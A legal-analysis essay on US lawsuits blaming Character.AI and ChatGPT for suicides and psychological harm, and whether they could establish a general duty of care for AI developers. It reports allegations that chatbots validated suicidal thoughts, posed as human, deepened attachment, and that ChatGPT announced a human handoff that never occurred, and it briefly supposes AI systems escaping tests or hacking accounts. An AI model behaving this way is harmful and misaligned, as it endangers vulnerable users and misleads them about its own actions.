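# Whether Chatbot Wrongful-Death Suits Could Create a General Duty of Care for AI

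## The lawsuits and the tort law behind them

Since October 2024, families in the United States have sued the companies behind AI chatbots over relatives who died by suicide after long exchanges with the software. The main defendants are Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with fictional characters; Google, which has close ties to Character.AI; and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The families rely mostly on tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people get compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury.

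Each suit is about one person or at most a few, but the suits also interest people who worry about much larger harms. American judges make much of tort law by deciding individual disputes, and an appeals court's reasoning in one case governs later cases that resemble it. A ruling that a chatbot company must take care to protect a distressed teenager might one day help victims of catastrophic misuse, in which people use an AI model to cause mass harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. It might also help victims of a loss of control, in which an AI system causes harm by acting against its developer's intentions and outside its limits. Whether it would help in either case depends on which claims the families win and on what kind of court decision they win them in.

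### What the families have to prove

In a tort suit, the injured person (the plaintiff) sues whoever allegedly caused the harm (the defendant), usually for money (damages). The plaintiff has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard of proof than a prosecutor must meet.

Negligence is the most general tort, and it is not tied to products or to any particular industry. A plaintiff who claims it must establish four things:

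- The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others.
- The defendant breached that duty by acting less carefully than a reasonable person or company would have.
- The breach caused the harm, both in the plain sense that the harm would ordinarily not have happened without it and in the legal sense that the link between them is not too remote.
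- The plaintiff suffered an actual injury. A near miss, however reckless, supports no claim.

Duty is the most important element here because judges decide whether a duty exists, and they generally decide it for a class of situations. Breach, causation and injury normally go to a jury, whose findings cover only the parties to that trial. If a jury found that carelessness at OpenAI caused one boy's death, that finding would not decide a case about another death. The chatbot suits may well be decided on these narrower questions. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal site, predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

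Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, even if it took every precaution. The plaintiff still has to prove a defect, and American law recognises three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit, such as a car built with a cracked brake line. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, so every car of that model has it. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning of a danger that buyers would not otherwise know about.

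The chatbot plaintiffs allege design and warning defects. A manufacturing defect would fit badly because it requires a unit that departs from its maker's plan, and these plaintiffs object to the plan itself. The parents of Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege in their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, that his death was "not a glitch" and that ChatGPT "was functioning exactly as designed".

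Some scholars oppose strict liability for AI. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* quotes John O. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that it compensates visible harm but discourages companies from deploying systems that do more good than harm. This is a serious objection to making developers pay for every injury their systems cause, but it is weaker against the claims in these suits because the families must still prove a defect.

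The strict-liability claims also depend on whether ChatGPT is a product, and courts have usually treated software as a service. If courts treat ChatGPT as a service too, those claims fail and the families must rely on negligence and consumer statutes. That would hurt the families, but it could help establish a general duty of care, because the remaining claims would force courts to say what care a chatbot company owes and to whom.

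Wrongful death is closer to a rule about who may sue than to a separate wrong. Under the old English common law, a claim for injury died with the injured person, and legislatures in the nineteenth century passed statutes to fix this. A wrongful-death claim compensates relatives for their own losses, such as financial support and companionship. A survival action, which families often bring alongside it, carries forward the claim that the dead person could have brought. Both require an underlying wrong. The Raines plead seven claims, in this order: two for strict product liability (design and warnings), two for negligence (also design and warnings), one under California's statute against unfair business practices, one for wrongful death, and a survival action. If the Raines win on wrongful death, it will be because they won on one of the first five claims, and any new duty would come from those.

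### Character.AI: one ruling, then a settlement

Megan Garcia filed the first suit in October 2024 in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died at 14, and she alleged that a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a television character had encouraged him to take his own life. She sued Character Technologies (the company behind the app), its two founders and Google. Her claims included strict liability, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and violation of Florida's law against deceptive trade practices.

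The defendants moved to dismiss the suit, asking the court to end it early because its allegations, even if true, broke no legal rule. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway denied most of the motion, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). She held that the app could count as a product for the purposes of the suit, was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech, and kept Google in the case. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) highlights the decision on Google because it lets plaintiffs sue a supplier of the underlying technology as well as the company whose name is on the app.

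No higher court reviewed her decision. In July 2025 the court refused to certify an immediate appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had brought similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes a "settlement in principle" with undisclosed terms and no admission of liability in the filings. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit for good cause.

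### OpenAI: from one suit to 33

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025. They named three OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, and left room to add employees and investors later. They blame design choices in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time: a memory that stored intimate details, a human-like manner, a strong tendency to agree with the user, and a push to keep conversations going. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm conversations twice before their son Adam died, first in May 2024 by replacing an outright refusal with an instruction to stay in the conversation, then in February 2025 by taking the subject off its list of disallowed content. If a jury believes that account, it is useful evidence of breach, because it suggests that OpenAI had already been running a safer version. OpenAI denies that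 its products were responsible for the death.

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had worked together on Garcia's case, filed seven more suits in November 2025. Four concern people who died: Amaurie Lacey, 17; Zane Shamblin, 23; Joshua Enneking, 26; and Joseph Ceccanti, 48. The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are users who say ChatGPT harmed them psychologically. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* case file lists claims of wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter, product liability, negligence and breach of consumer protection law.

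Assisted suicide and manslaughter are crimes, but the plaintiffs seem to include them in these civil suits at least partly to support a theory called negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute can itself prove, or nearly prove, carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces the plaintiffs' count, in which four of the eight suits (these seven and Raine) use that theory and five claim wrongful death.

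Eight suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT were pending in two California counties. California allows a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge takes many similar suits for pretrial rulings and test trials. The plaintiffs in the seven November suits asked for one, and OpenAI supported them. The Raines opposed it. They had filed early and had their own lawyers, so joining the other cases could have delayed theirs. First County Bank also opposed it. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman killed by her son after, the estate alleges, ChatGPT had fed his delusions.

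Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve cases: the original eight, the Adams suit, and three newer ones from San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles counties. The proceeding is officially named *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, number 5431. Murphy also froze discovery motions and all challenges to the complaints until a permanent judge took over, which postponed rulings on the main legal questions.

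The judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August 2026, with four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By then the litigation named Microsoft as well as OpenAI. In October the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued over his son's death. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced his suit together with two from living users who describe episodes of psychosis. By December 1, 2026, the proceeding held 33 suits, as reported in The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newspaper still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central legal question. OpenAI argues that it is a service, while the families point to the company's design decisions.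 OpenAI can make its argument in a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss, or later, once both sides have gathered evidence.

Some of the litigation is outside this proceeding. A federal suit over the Connecticut killing and the son's suicide is going ahead because Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss it or pause it in favour of the state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. Those suits could bring heavy penalties, but they are unlikely to clarify much about a duty of care, because a state can prove deception without showing that OpenAI owed anyone such a duty.

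### What each outcome is worth as law

A settlement is a contract that sets no precedent, and nobody outside it can rely on it. Settlements can still coincide with changes in how companies operate. In October 2025, while the suits were pending, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. But no court ordered that change, and a rival with the same design has no new obligation. Settling also gives defendants some control over which questions reach an appeals court. A company can pay to avoid a bad precedent, and it has the most reason to do so in the cases it is most likely to lose.

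A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, though other judges may follow it if they find it convincing. In earlier suits against social media companies, two courts in California took different approaches to whether a platform is a product. In 2023 a state trial court dismissed a negligent-design claim because it found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal judge examined the platforms feature by feature and declined to give a single answer.

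Judge Conway's order in Garcia's case is of this kind, and it is limited in two other ways. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she took Garcia's allegations as true and decided only that they were enough for the case to proceed. She was also a federal judge applying Florida tort law, on which the Florida Supreme Court has the last word. Even if a federal appeals court had upheld her order, Florida's courts could have disagreed.

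Judge Schulman's rulings will have more practical influence than most trial rulings because one decision on a shared question can affect 33 suits at once and determine how much they settle for. But the rulings would not bind a judge in Los Angeles hearing a suit over an AI-assisted cyberattack.

In California, a published Court of Appeal decision binds every trial court in the state unless another Court of Appeal has ruled the other way, and a state Supreme Court decision binds them all. Murphy designated the First Appellate District to review the coordinated cases. Because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, that court's opinions would matter for many later suits against the company, including ones unrelated to mental health.

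So far the suicide suits have produced settlements, one substantial trial-court ruling on the merits of the claims, and several procedural orders, but no binding appellate law. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for coordination in November 2025, they conceded "a paucity of appellate authority" on chatbot harms. Garcia's case ended before any appeal, and the central question in the California cases was still in dispute a year later.

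Because of the rules on appeals, early precedent is somewhat more likely to come from a defeat for the families than from a victory. If Schulman sustains a demurrer and ends a suit, the family can appeal as of right. If he overrules it, OpenAI must either wait until after a trial or ask the Court of Appeal for early review, which that court may refuse. Garcia's case went the second way under similar federal rules. She won the early ruling, the court refused to allow an immediate appeal, and the parties settled.

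Even a published opinion binds only on the point it decides. If the First District held that OpenAI owed Adam Raine, a 16-year-old subscriber, a duty to design ChatGPT with reasonable care for his safety, trial courts across California would have to apply that holding to other young subscribers. Someone injured by a stranger who had used ChatGPT to plan an attack could also cite the opinion, but would have to persuade a court that its reasoning extends to people who never used ChatGPT.

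## Who owes a duty of care, and to whom

Whether a stranger could rely on a ruling in the Raines' favour depends partly on the source of the duty in that ruling. In California and Florida, where most of the suits began, judges start from a general duty that already covers almost everyone, and a company that wants an exemption has to justify it. If judges instead had to create a duty for chatbot companies, they might create a narrow one, and every new group of victims would have to ask for another.

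### The default rule

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law by a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, has much the same rule in section 7. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care, and courts should make exceptions only for whole classes of cases and only for a stated reason of principle or policy. Florida's similar rule comes from case law. In McCain v. Florida Power Corporation (1992), a case in which a worker's trenching machine hit a buried power cable, the state's Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever a human activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others".

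Under these rules, a company can owe a duty to someone who is not its customer. In Hacala v. Bird Rides (2023), a pedestrian tripped at dusk over a badly parked rental scooter. She alleged that Bird could track its scooters through its app but had not removed badly parked ones or lit them properly. The California Court of Appeal held that Bird owed her a duty, although she had rented nothing and a customer had parked the scooter. Bird's position is fairly similar to that of a company that monitors its AI model remotely while a user puts it to dangerous use.

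van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that AI developers already owe this duty to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. Their examples include a computer worm that escapes from a company's own tests and a model that hacks bank accounts because a user told it to make money. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, goes a little further and calls ordinary negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The two works share an author, so they are not independent support, but the rule they rely on is standard. The families plead it too. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), Zane Shamblin's parents accuse OpenAI of breaching a duty of reasonable care, which is the ordinary duty.

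Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, an article for practising lawyers, stresses that courts have not adopted a generalised duty for AI and that duty is unresolved in the Raine case. That is accurate, but a general duty of care already exists, and no appellate court has yet applied it to a chatbot company or exempted one. The suits could produce the first binding decision on whether AI companies are exempt.

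### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

By default, people who create or increase a risk owe a duty of care. Someone who did not create or increase a danger usually has no duty to protect others from it, so a passer-by may legally walk past a drowning stranger. The main exception is a special relationship, such as a hospital's with its patients. California's Supreme Court has also relied on this exception to require psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten.

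In suicide cases this distinction has often protected defendants, because courts saw them as bystanders to someone else's act. The leading California example is Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988). Kenneth Nally killed himself in 1979 after pastors at his church had counselled him. They knew he had recently taken an overdose, and his parents sued them, mainly for not sending him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that non-therapist counsellors owe no such duty. Earlier decisions had imposed a duty to prevent suicide only on hospitals with patients in their care. The link between the pastors' omissions and the death was weak, since several doctors had also seen him, and the court feared that liability would discourage people from offering help. Justice Marcus Kaufman agreed with the result but thought the pastors did owe a duty.

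OpenAI can use Nally against the families' allegation that ChatGPT did not end the conversations or get a human involved. The case is less useful against the allegation that ChatGPT made things worse. Shamblin's parents say ChatGPT accumulated details of his suicidal thoughts while giving validation and guidance that increased the danger. The court's worry about discouraging help is also weaker for a company that sells subscriptions than for a church, though OpenAI could fairly reply that a cautious chatbot might cut off people with nobody else to talk to.

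The distinction between creating a risk and being a bystander to it will matter at least as much in misuse cases. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff says that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, which would mean OpenAI created a risk. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, an argument that treats the company as a bystander.

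### Judge Conway's reasoning in Garcia

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants also argued that they were bystanders because they had no special relationship with Sewell Setzer. Florida courts hold a defendant liable for someone else's suicide only if the defendant had a legal duty, which can arise from taking custody and control of the person. Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that Garcia conceded the defendants never had physical custody or control of her son. Garcia relied instead on the company's control over its app, which she said targeted minors, but Conway observed that she had cited no authority for that argument.

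Conway found a duty anyway, through the general rule in McCain. She added one condition from a later Florida appeals decision, that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. She pointed to allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers, including one that Google employees had warned, before Character.AI existed, that users might read too much meaning into text from systems of this kind. She held that by releasing the app to the public, the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that they could control. They therefore owed a duty either to lessen the risk or to make sure others were sufficiently protected from it.

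That reasoning does not depend on Setzer's age, his subscription or his suicide, and "others" could include people who never opened the app. The reasoning would therefore extend easily to catastrophic cases, but it is only a few sentences long. Conway did not explain why the general rule should prevail over the Florida suicide decisions she had just cited. She also treated the defendants as a group, although Character Technologies launched the app. An appeals court could have faulted her on either point.

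Her condition about control could also apply differently to different AI developers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor it, change it or withdraw it. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download gives up most of that power. It could argue that it no longer controls the risk, though a court might answer that it had full control until it published them.

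### How California decides on exceptions

In California, a defendant who wants an exemption from the general duty of care in section 1714 has to justify it under the seven factors listed in Rowland v. Christian (1968). The California Supreme Court has made clear in later cases that judges weigh these factors to decide whether to limit the duty, so plaintiffs do not have to satisfy them to establish it.

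Judges apply the factors to categories of conduct. In Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery (2011), a truck driver had stopped beside a freeway to eat, and a motorist who veered off the road hit the truck and died. The grocery chain argued that its driver owed the motorist no duty. The California Supreme Court considered whether stopping beside freeways in general is likely enough to lead to collisions, and refused to exempt such stops from the duty of care. If judges decided duty on the facts of one accident, they would take over the jury's work and give little guidance for other cases.

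The case for an exemption from the duty of care depends heavily on how the category of conduct is described. An exemption is much harder to justify for "designing a chatbot that keeps suicidal teenagers talking" than for "publishing text that a reader might misuse," and plaintiffs and defendants can each claim that their description fits ChatGPT.

The closest model for the ChatGPT cases is the 2023 ruling in *Social Media Cases*, another coordinated proceeding. Children and parents had sued the owners of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over addiction and the harm that followed, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl weighed the factors on a demurrer.

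- Foreseeability of harm is the most important factor. Kuhl relied on allegations that the companies' own research and independent medical studies had put them on notice. Catastrophic misuse may do well here, because AI companies themselves warn about it, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect such warnings to count as evidence that it was foreseeable.
- Certainty that the plaintiff suffered injury matters mostly when the harm is intangible. In a wrongful-death case it is not in doubt.
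- Closeness of the connection between conduct and injury is harder for plaintiffs when somebody else acted in between. Judges then consider whether that person's act was foreseeable. Kuhl rejected the companies' argument that the harm was several steps removed from their design choices, and left the details to a jury.
- Moral blame attaches to a defendant who could have averted a foreseeable harm and did not, especially if the victims had little power. Kuhl contrasted unsophisticated minors with companies that had total control over their platforms. The Raines' claim that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm would count here.
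- The policy of preventing future harm usually favours a duty, since companies that have to pay for injuries are likely to change their conduct.
- The burden on the defendant, and the consequences for the community, are often the best argument for an exemption. The social media companies warned of liability without any limiting principle, and Kuhl was not persuaded.
- Insurance favours a duty if defendants can buy it. The companies did not show that they could not. A developer facing claims for a mass-casualty attack might have better evidence.

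Burden is the factor most likely to separate the suicide cases from the catastrophic ones. In Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that employers could foresee workers carrying COVID-19 home to their families, but it refused to recognise a duty to those families because the potential liability was so large that it would burden employers, the courts and the public. A developer whose model helped someone start an epidemic would cite that decision. The victims could reply that employers faced a virus that was already everywhere, while the developer had helped to release a new one. The victims' argument seems better, but Kuciemba shows that a court may refuse to impose a duty when a foreseeable harm is too widespread.

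Refusing exemptions also has a drawback, because it leaves more to juries. The policy group Fathom worries about jurors without expertise deciding, years later, whether a company chose sensible tests and safeguards in a young field. A court could recognise a broad duty without telling developers much about what it requires.

### Negligence without a product

Kuhl let the general negligence claim go ahead but dismissed all four product claims, because in her view a social media platform is not a product. Two of the four alleged negligent design and negligent failure to warn, but she dismissed them too because the plaintiffs had based them on product law. The Raines' two negligence claims also concern design and warnings. If Judge Schulman took the same approach, the Raines would probably need to recast these claims as carelessness in how OpenAI runs ChatGPT.

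Plaintiffs could still win on negligence. In January 2026, Meta argued again that a federal law protecting websites from liability for other people's posts barred a suit by a plaintiff known as K.G.M., and Kuhl (2026) referred the company to her earlier ruling. *The platform is the product*, on SCOCAblog, reports that a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in K.G.M.'s case in March, although the product claims never reached the jury.

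A negligence ruling of this kind would be more useful for addressing catastrophic risk than a ruling that ChatGPT is a defective product. Ramakrishnan points out that product law would struggle to cover a developer's dangerous use of a model inside the company, or its failure to protect a model from theft. Negligence can cover both, but product makers contest how far ordinary negligence reaches beyond defects, most prominently in California litigation over Gilead's HIV drugs.

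Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, strongly disagrees with Kuhl's 2023 ruling and doubts that it will survive appeal. His post concerns the same court's later dismissal of suits by school districts, so the duty Kuhl recognised towards young users did not extend to every institution that said it had also been harmed.

### Information, distress and lost money

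Some scholars, including the law professor Jane Bambauer, doubt that the general duty extends to people who merely supply information, and court decisions support their view. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. In McCollum v. CBS (1988), a California court rejected a wrongful-death claim over a suicide allegedly caused by song lyrics, partly because the suicide was not foreseeable and partly because the First Amendment protected the lyrics.

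The main authority on the other side is Weirum v. RKO General (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city, and two teenage listeners racing to reach him forced a motorist off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld the station's liability because its broadcast had created the danger. The motorist had no connection to the contest, though Kuhl described him as a listener. The case is therefore more helpful to strangers whom an AI user injures.

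Chatbots fall somewhere between the encyclopedia and the radio contest. A publisher sends the same words to everyone, while ChatGPT writes its replies for one person, whose state of mind may be plain from the conversation. But Kuhl allowed the social media claims because they concerned the companies' conduct apart from the content on their platforms, and in the suicide cases much of the alleged harm came from the words themselves. The families will have to present those words as the result of design choices. The objection that the harm came from words would have some force in a case about instructions for making a pathogen. It would have much less if an AI system broke into a computer network itself, because the system would be doing far more than supplying information.

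The type of harm also limits the duty. The default duty protects people's bodies and property, and negligence law covers purely emotional or financial harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the examples of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer and a chatbot that distresses a child with sexual talk. On his reading of current law, the developer would owe no duty in either case, however careless it had been. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things the law would treat as crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This would be a new duty, and the living plaintiffs in the ChatGPT suits, who allege mainly psychological harm, need it more than the bereaved families do. Kuhl's ruling helps them somewhat because she accepted that harm to young users' minds could be foreseeable and substantial, though her plaintiffs also alleged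 physical injuries such as anorexia.

Financial loss could matter more in a catastrophe. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles displaced thousands of households, local businesses sued for lost income. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), the California Supreme Court held that the gas company owed them no duty to prevent purely economic loss. Deaths from an engineered pathogen would fall well within the default rule. A cyberattack that stopped card payments for a week, however, might ruin thousands of firms without injuring anyone or damaging equipment. Under the gas leak decision, most of those firms would probably have no negligence claim against the developer whose model made the attack possible.

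## What counts as a design defect in a chatbot

Unlike the negligence claim that Judge Kuhl let go ahead, the families' strict-liability claims require a court to accept that a chatbot is a product and a jury to find its design defective. The defect finding matters more for catastrophic risk than the product ruling, because it concerns one feature and one danger.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

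American judges developed strict product liability in cases about physical objects such as cars and water heaters. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption, but it also includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough. A European Union directive classifies software as a product, while American judges are still deciding app by app whether it is one.

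Courts have mostly declined to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom pickers who had relied on an encyclopedia lost their negligence claim. They also lost their strict liability claim, because the Ninth Circuit held that the information in a book is not a product. The court contrasted the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots rely on them much as they rely on a compass. It also suggested in passing that software that fails to produce its intended result might be a product. A chatbot is hard to classify under this distinction because it is a tool, like a chart, but its output is prose, like an encyclopedia's.

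In Garcia's case, Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida distinguished the sexual content of Setzer's conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide from choices that Character Technologies had made in designing the app. The company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programmed the characters with human mannerisms. Garcia's product claims could go ahead so far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Conway relied partly on a Florida suit in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver, a claim that had nothing to do with the ideas in the app.

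She added that Setzer's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning favors plaintiffs, since a lawyer can trace nearly any harmful reply to some design choice. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between an app's design and its content "illusory", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check that the government could not constitutionally require. That argument weakened in June 2025, when the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages.

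Goldman's objection to the line itself works for some features but not others. A jury could find that an app needed an age check without reading any conversations, but it would have to read a chatbot's flattery to find that there was too much of it. The flattery claim is therefore much closer to a complaint about words. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that Conway treated the app as a product for this purpose without holding that it is one, so the order left that hard question open.

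SCOCAblog explains that Kuhl dismissed the social media product claims partly because platforms are intangible and people use them differently. In Neville v. Snap, a suit over minors who died after buying fentanyl from other Snapchat users, another California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims past the demurrer. SCOCAblog argues that a service involves human judgment for a particular customer, while an app delivers the same automated features to everyone. ChatGPT looks like a product on the question of human judgment, since no person at OpenAI writes its replies. But OpenAI can argue more convincingly than Meta that it gives each customer something different, because ChatGPT composes new text for every user and its memory adapts to them. The families can answer that everyone uses the same model.

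### Suppliers of the underlying model

Many companies build chatbots on models that somebody else developed, so the claims against Google could matter well beyond Character.AI. Conway let two theories behind those claims go forward.

One theory treats Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, the maker of a part is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building the part into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. Conway said it would not be enough for Character Technologies to have used technology similar to LaMDA, an earlier Google language model, if Google had simply made that technology public. But Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips Google supplied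 through its cloud service. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

The other theory is aiding and abetting, which requires an underlying wrong, actual knowledge of it and substantial help. Failing to know through carelessness is not enough. Conway found it plausible that Google had actual knowledge, because its own employees had researched the dangers of its models. She found its help substantial because it had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. She contrasted this with Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided the Islamic State, whose members had used the same services as everyone else.

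Goldman reads the order as a threat to any company that lets others build on its model. The part about integration is narrower, because a developer that sells standard access to thousands of businesses takes no part in designing their apps. The part about defective components is a bigger threat, because a developer could be liable for supplying a defective part if its model readily helped people make weapons in every app that used it.

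Aiding and abetting would be a weak theory for victims of catastrophic misuse. A terrorist who buys an ordinary subscription is like the Islamic State using Twitter, and the developer would seldom know of the plan. The theory would be stronger if the developer's staff had read the conversations and left the account open.

### Two tests for a defect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account the feasibility, cost and availability of a safer alternative.

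States use these tests differently. Under the Restatement, a plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in Aubin v. Union Carbide (2015) and kept the consumer-expectations test, though an alternative can still be useful evidence. California plaintiffs can use either test. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), once they show that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That rule would help people suing AI companies, because the companies hold most of the data on how well their safeguards work.

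The Raines plead the consumer-expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. The test suits them because few parents would expect a homework helper to discuss suicide methods with their son. But in Soule v. General Motors (1994) the California Supreme Court reserved this test for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI can argue that chatbots are too new and complicated for that. That argument would be stronger in a case about weapons, because ordinary users might expect a chatbot not to help make a pathogen but would have no idea how reliable its filter ought to be. Courts would therefore probably decide catastrophic cases by weighing a design's risks against its utility.

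### The defects alleged so far

The plaintiffs allege several defects. Most of the allegations against OpenAI below come from the complaint Edelson PC filed for the Raines. The claim about a false handoff comes from the Shamblin suit, as summarised by McGuireWoods. The safer designs are illustrations, except for the refusal rule, which the Raines say OpenAI once used.

| Feature | Allegation | Possible safer design |
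|---|---|---|
| Human-like manner | Character.AI's characters stuttered, appeared to type, and often insisted that they were real people. OpenAI gave ChatGPT mannerisms that suggested human empathy. | Regular, plain reminders that the user is talking to software |
| Flattery | ChatGPT mirrored and affirmed what users felt, including suicidal thoughts. | Training that penalises agreement when a user may be in danger |
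| Memory | ChatGPT stored intimate details and used them to deepen the user's attachment. | No stored memory for minors or for sensitive subjects |
| Weak interruption | OpenAI told ChatGPT never to "change or quit the conversation" about self-harm. ChatGPT also announced a handoff to a human that did not happen. | The earlier refusal rule, or a working transfer to a counsellor |
| Missing age checks | Character.AI did not confirm ages, and app stores rated it suitable for 12-year-olds until August 2024. | Age verification and a separate version for minors |

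The Raines also list ChatGPT's round-the-clock availability, which is hard to call a defect when crisis lines are open all night too.

Proving that OpenAI once used the refusal rule would spare the Raines the usual expert evidence that an alternative design was feasible. That past use would be much weaker evidence that the rule was safer overall.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10 million conversations a year with a chatbot touch on suicide, and that the user is in immediate danger in 20,000 of them. These numbers are invented. A plaintiff proposes a design that detects the danger, ends the conversation and connects the user to a crisis counsellor.

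- **Detection.** The system catches 80% of the dangerous conversations, which is 16,000. It also wrongly flags 2% of the rest, about 200,000, so more than nine in ten alarms are false.
- **Deaths avoided.** Without the change, 1% of the 16,000 users would die, which is 160 people. The counsellors prevent a quarter of those deaths, or 40.
- **Deaths caused.** One in 50,000 of the people wrongly cut off dies after losing a conversation that was helping. That is 4 deaths, which leaves a net saving of 36.
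- **Cost.** Counsellors cost $20 million. At $50 for each wrongly ended conversation, false alarms cost another $10 million.

The safer design therefore costs about $830,000 per life saved. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so on these figures the chatbot without the safeguard would be defective. Judges do not tell juries to use such a figure, and a company that used one might offend a jury, but expert witnesses can present a similar comparison.

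The safeguard would still be worth having if it cost ten times as much. The harm to people wrongly cut off matters far more than the cost. If one in 5,000 of them died, instead of one in 50,000, the safeguard would cause as many deaths as it prevented. OpenAI's best defence is probably to point to this harm, so plaintiffs might do better to propose bringing in a counsellor without ending the conversation.

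### The same test on a weapons safeguard

Now suppose the proposed safeguard is a filter that blocks help with making a pathogen. It also costs $30 million a year, including the time of researchers it wrongly blocks. An attack made possible by the model would kill a million people, and the filter would halve the chance of such an attack. These numbers are invented too.

If the chance of an attack without the filter is 1 in 10,000 a year, the filter prevents an average of 50 deaths a year, at a cost of $600,000 per death prevented. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, it prevents an average of 0.05 deaths a year, at $600 million per death prevented. The chatbot is defective under the first assumption but not the second.

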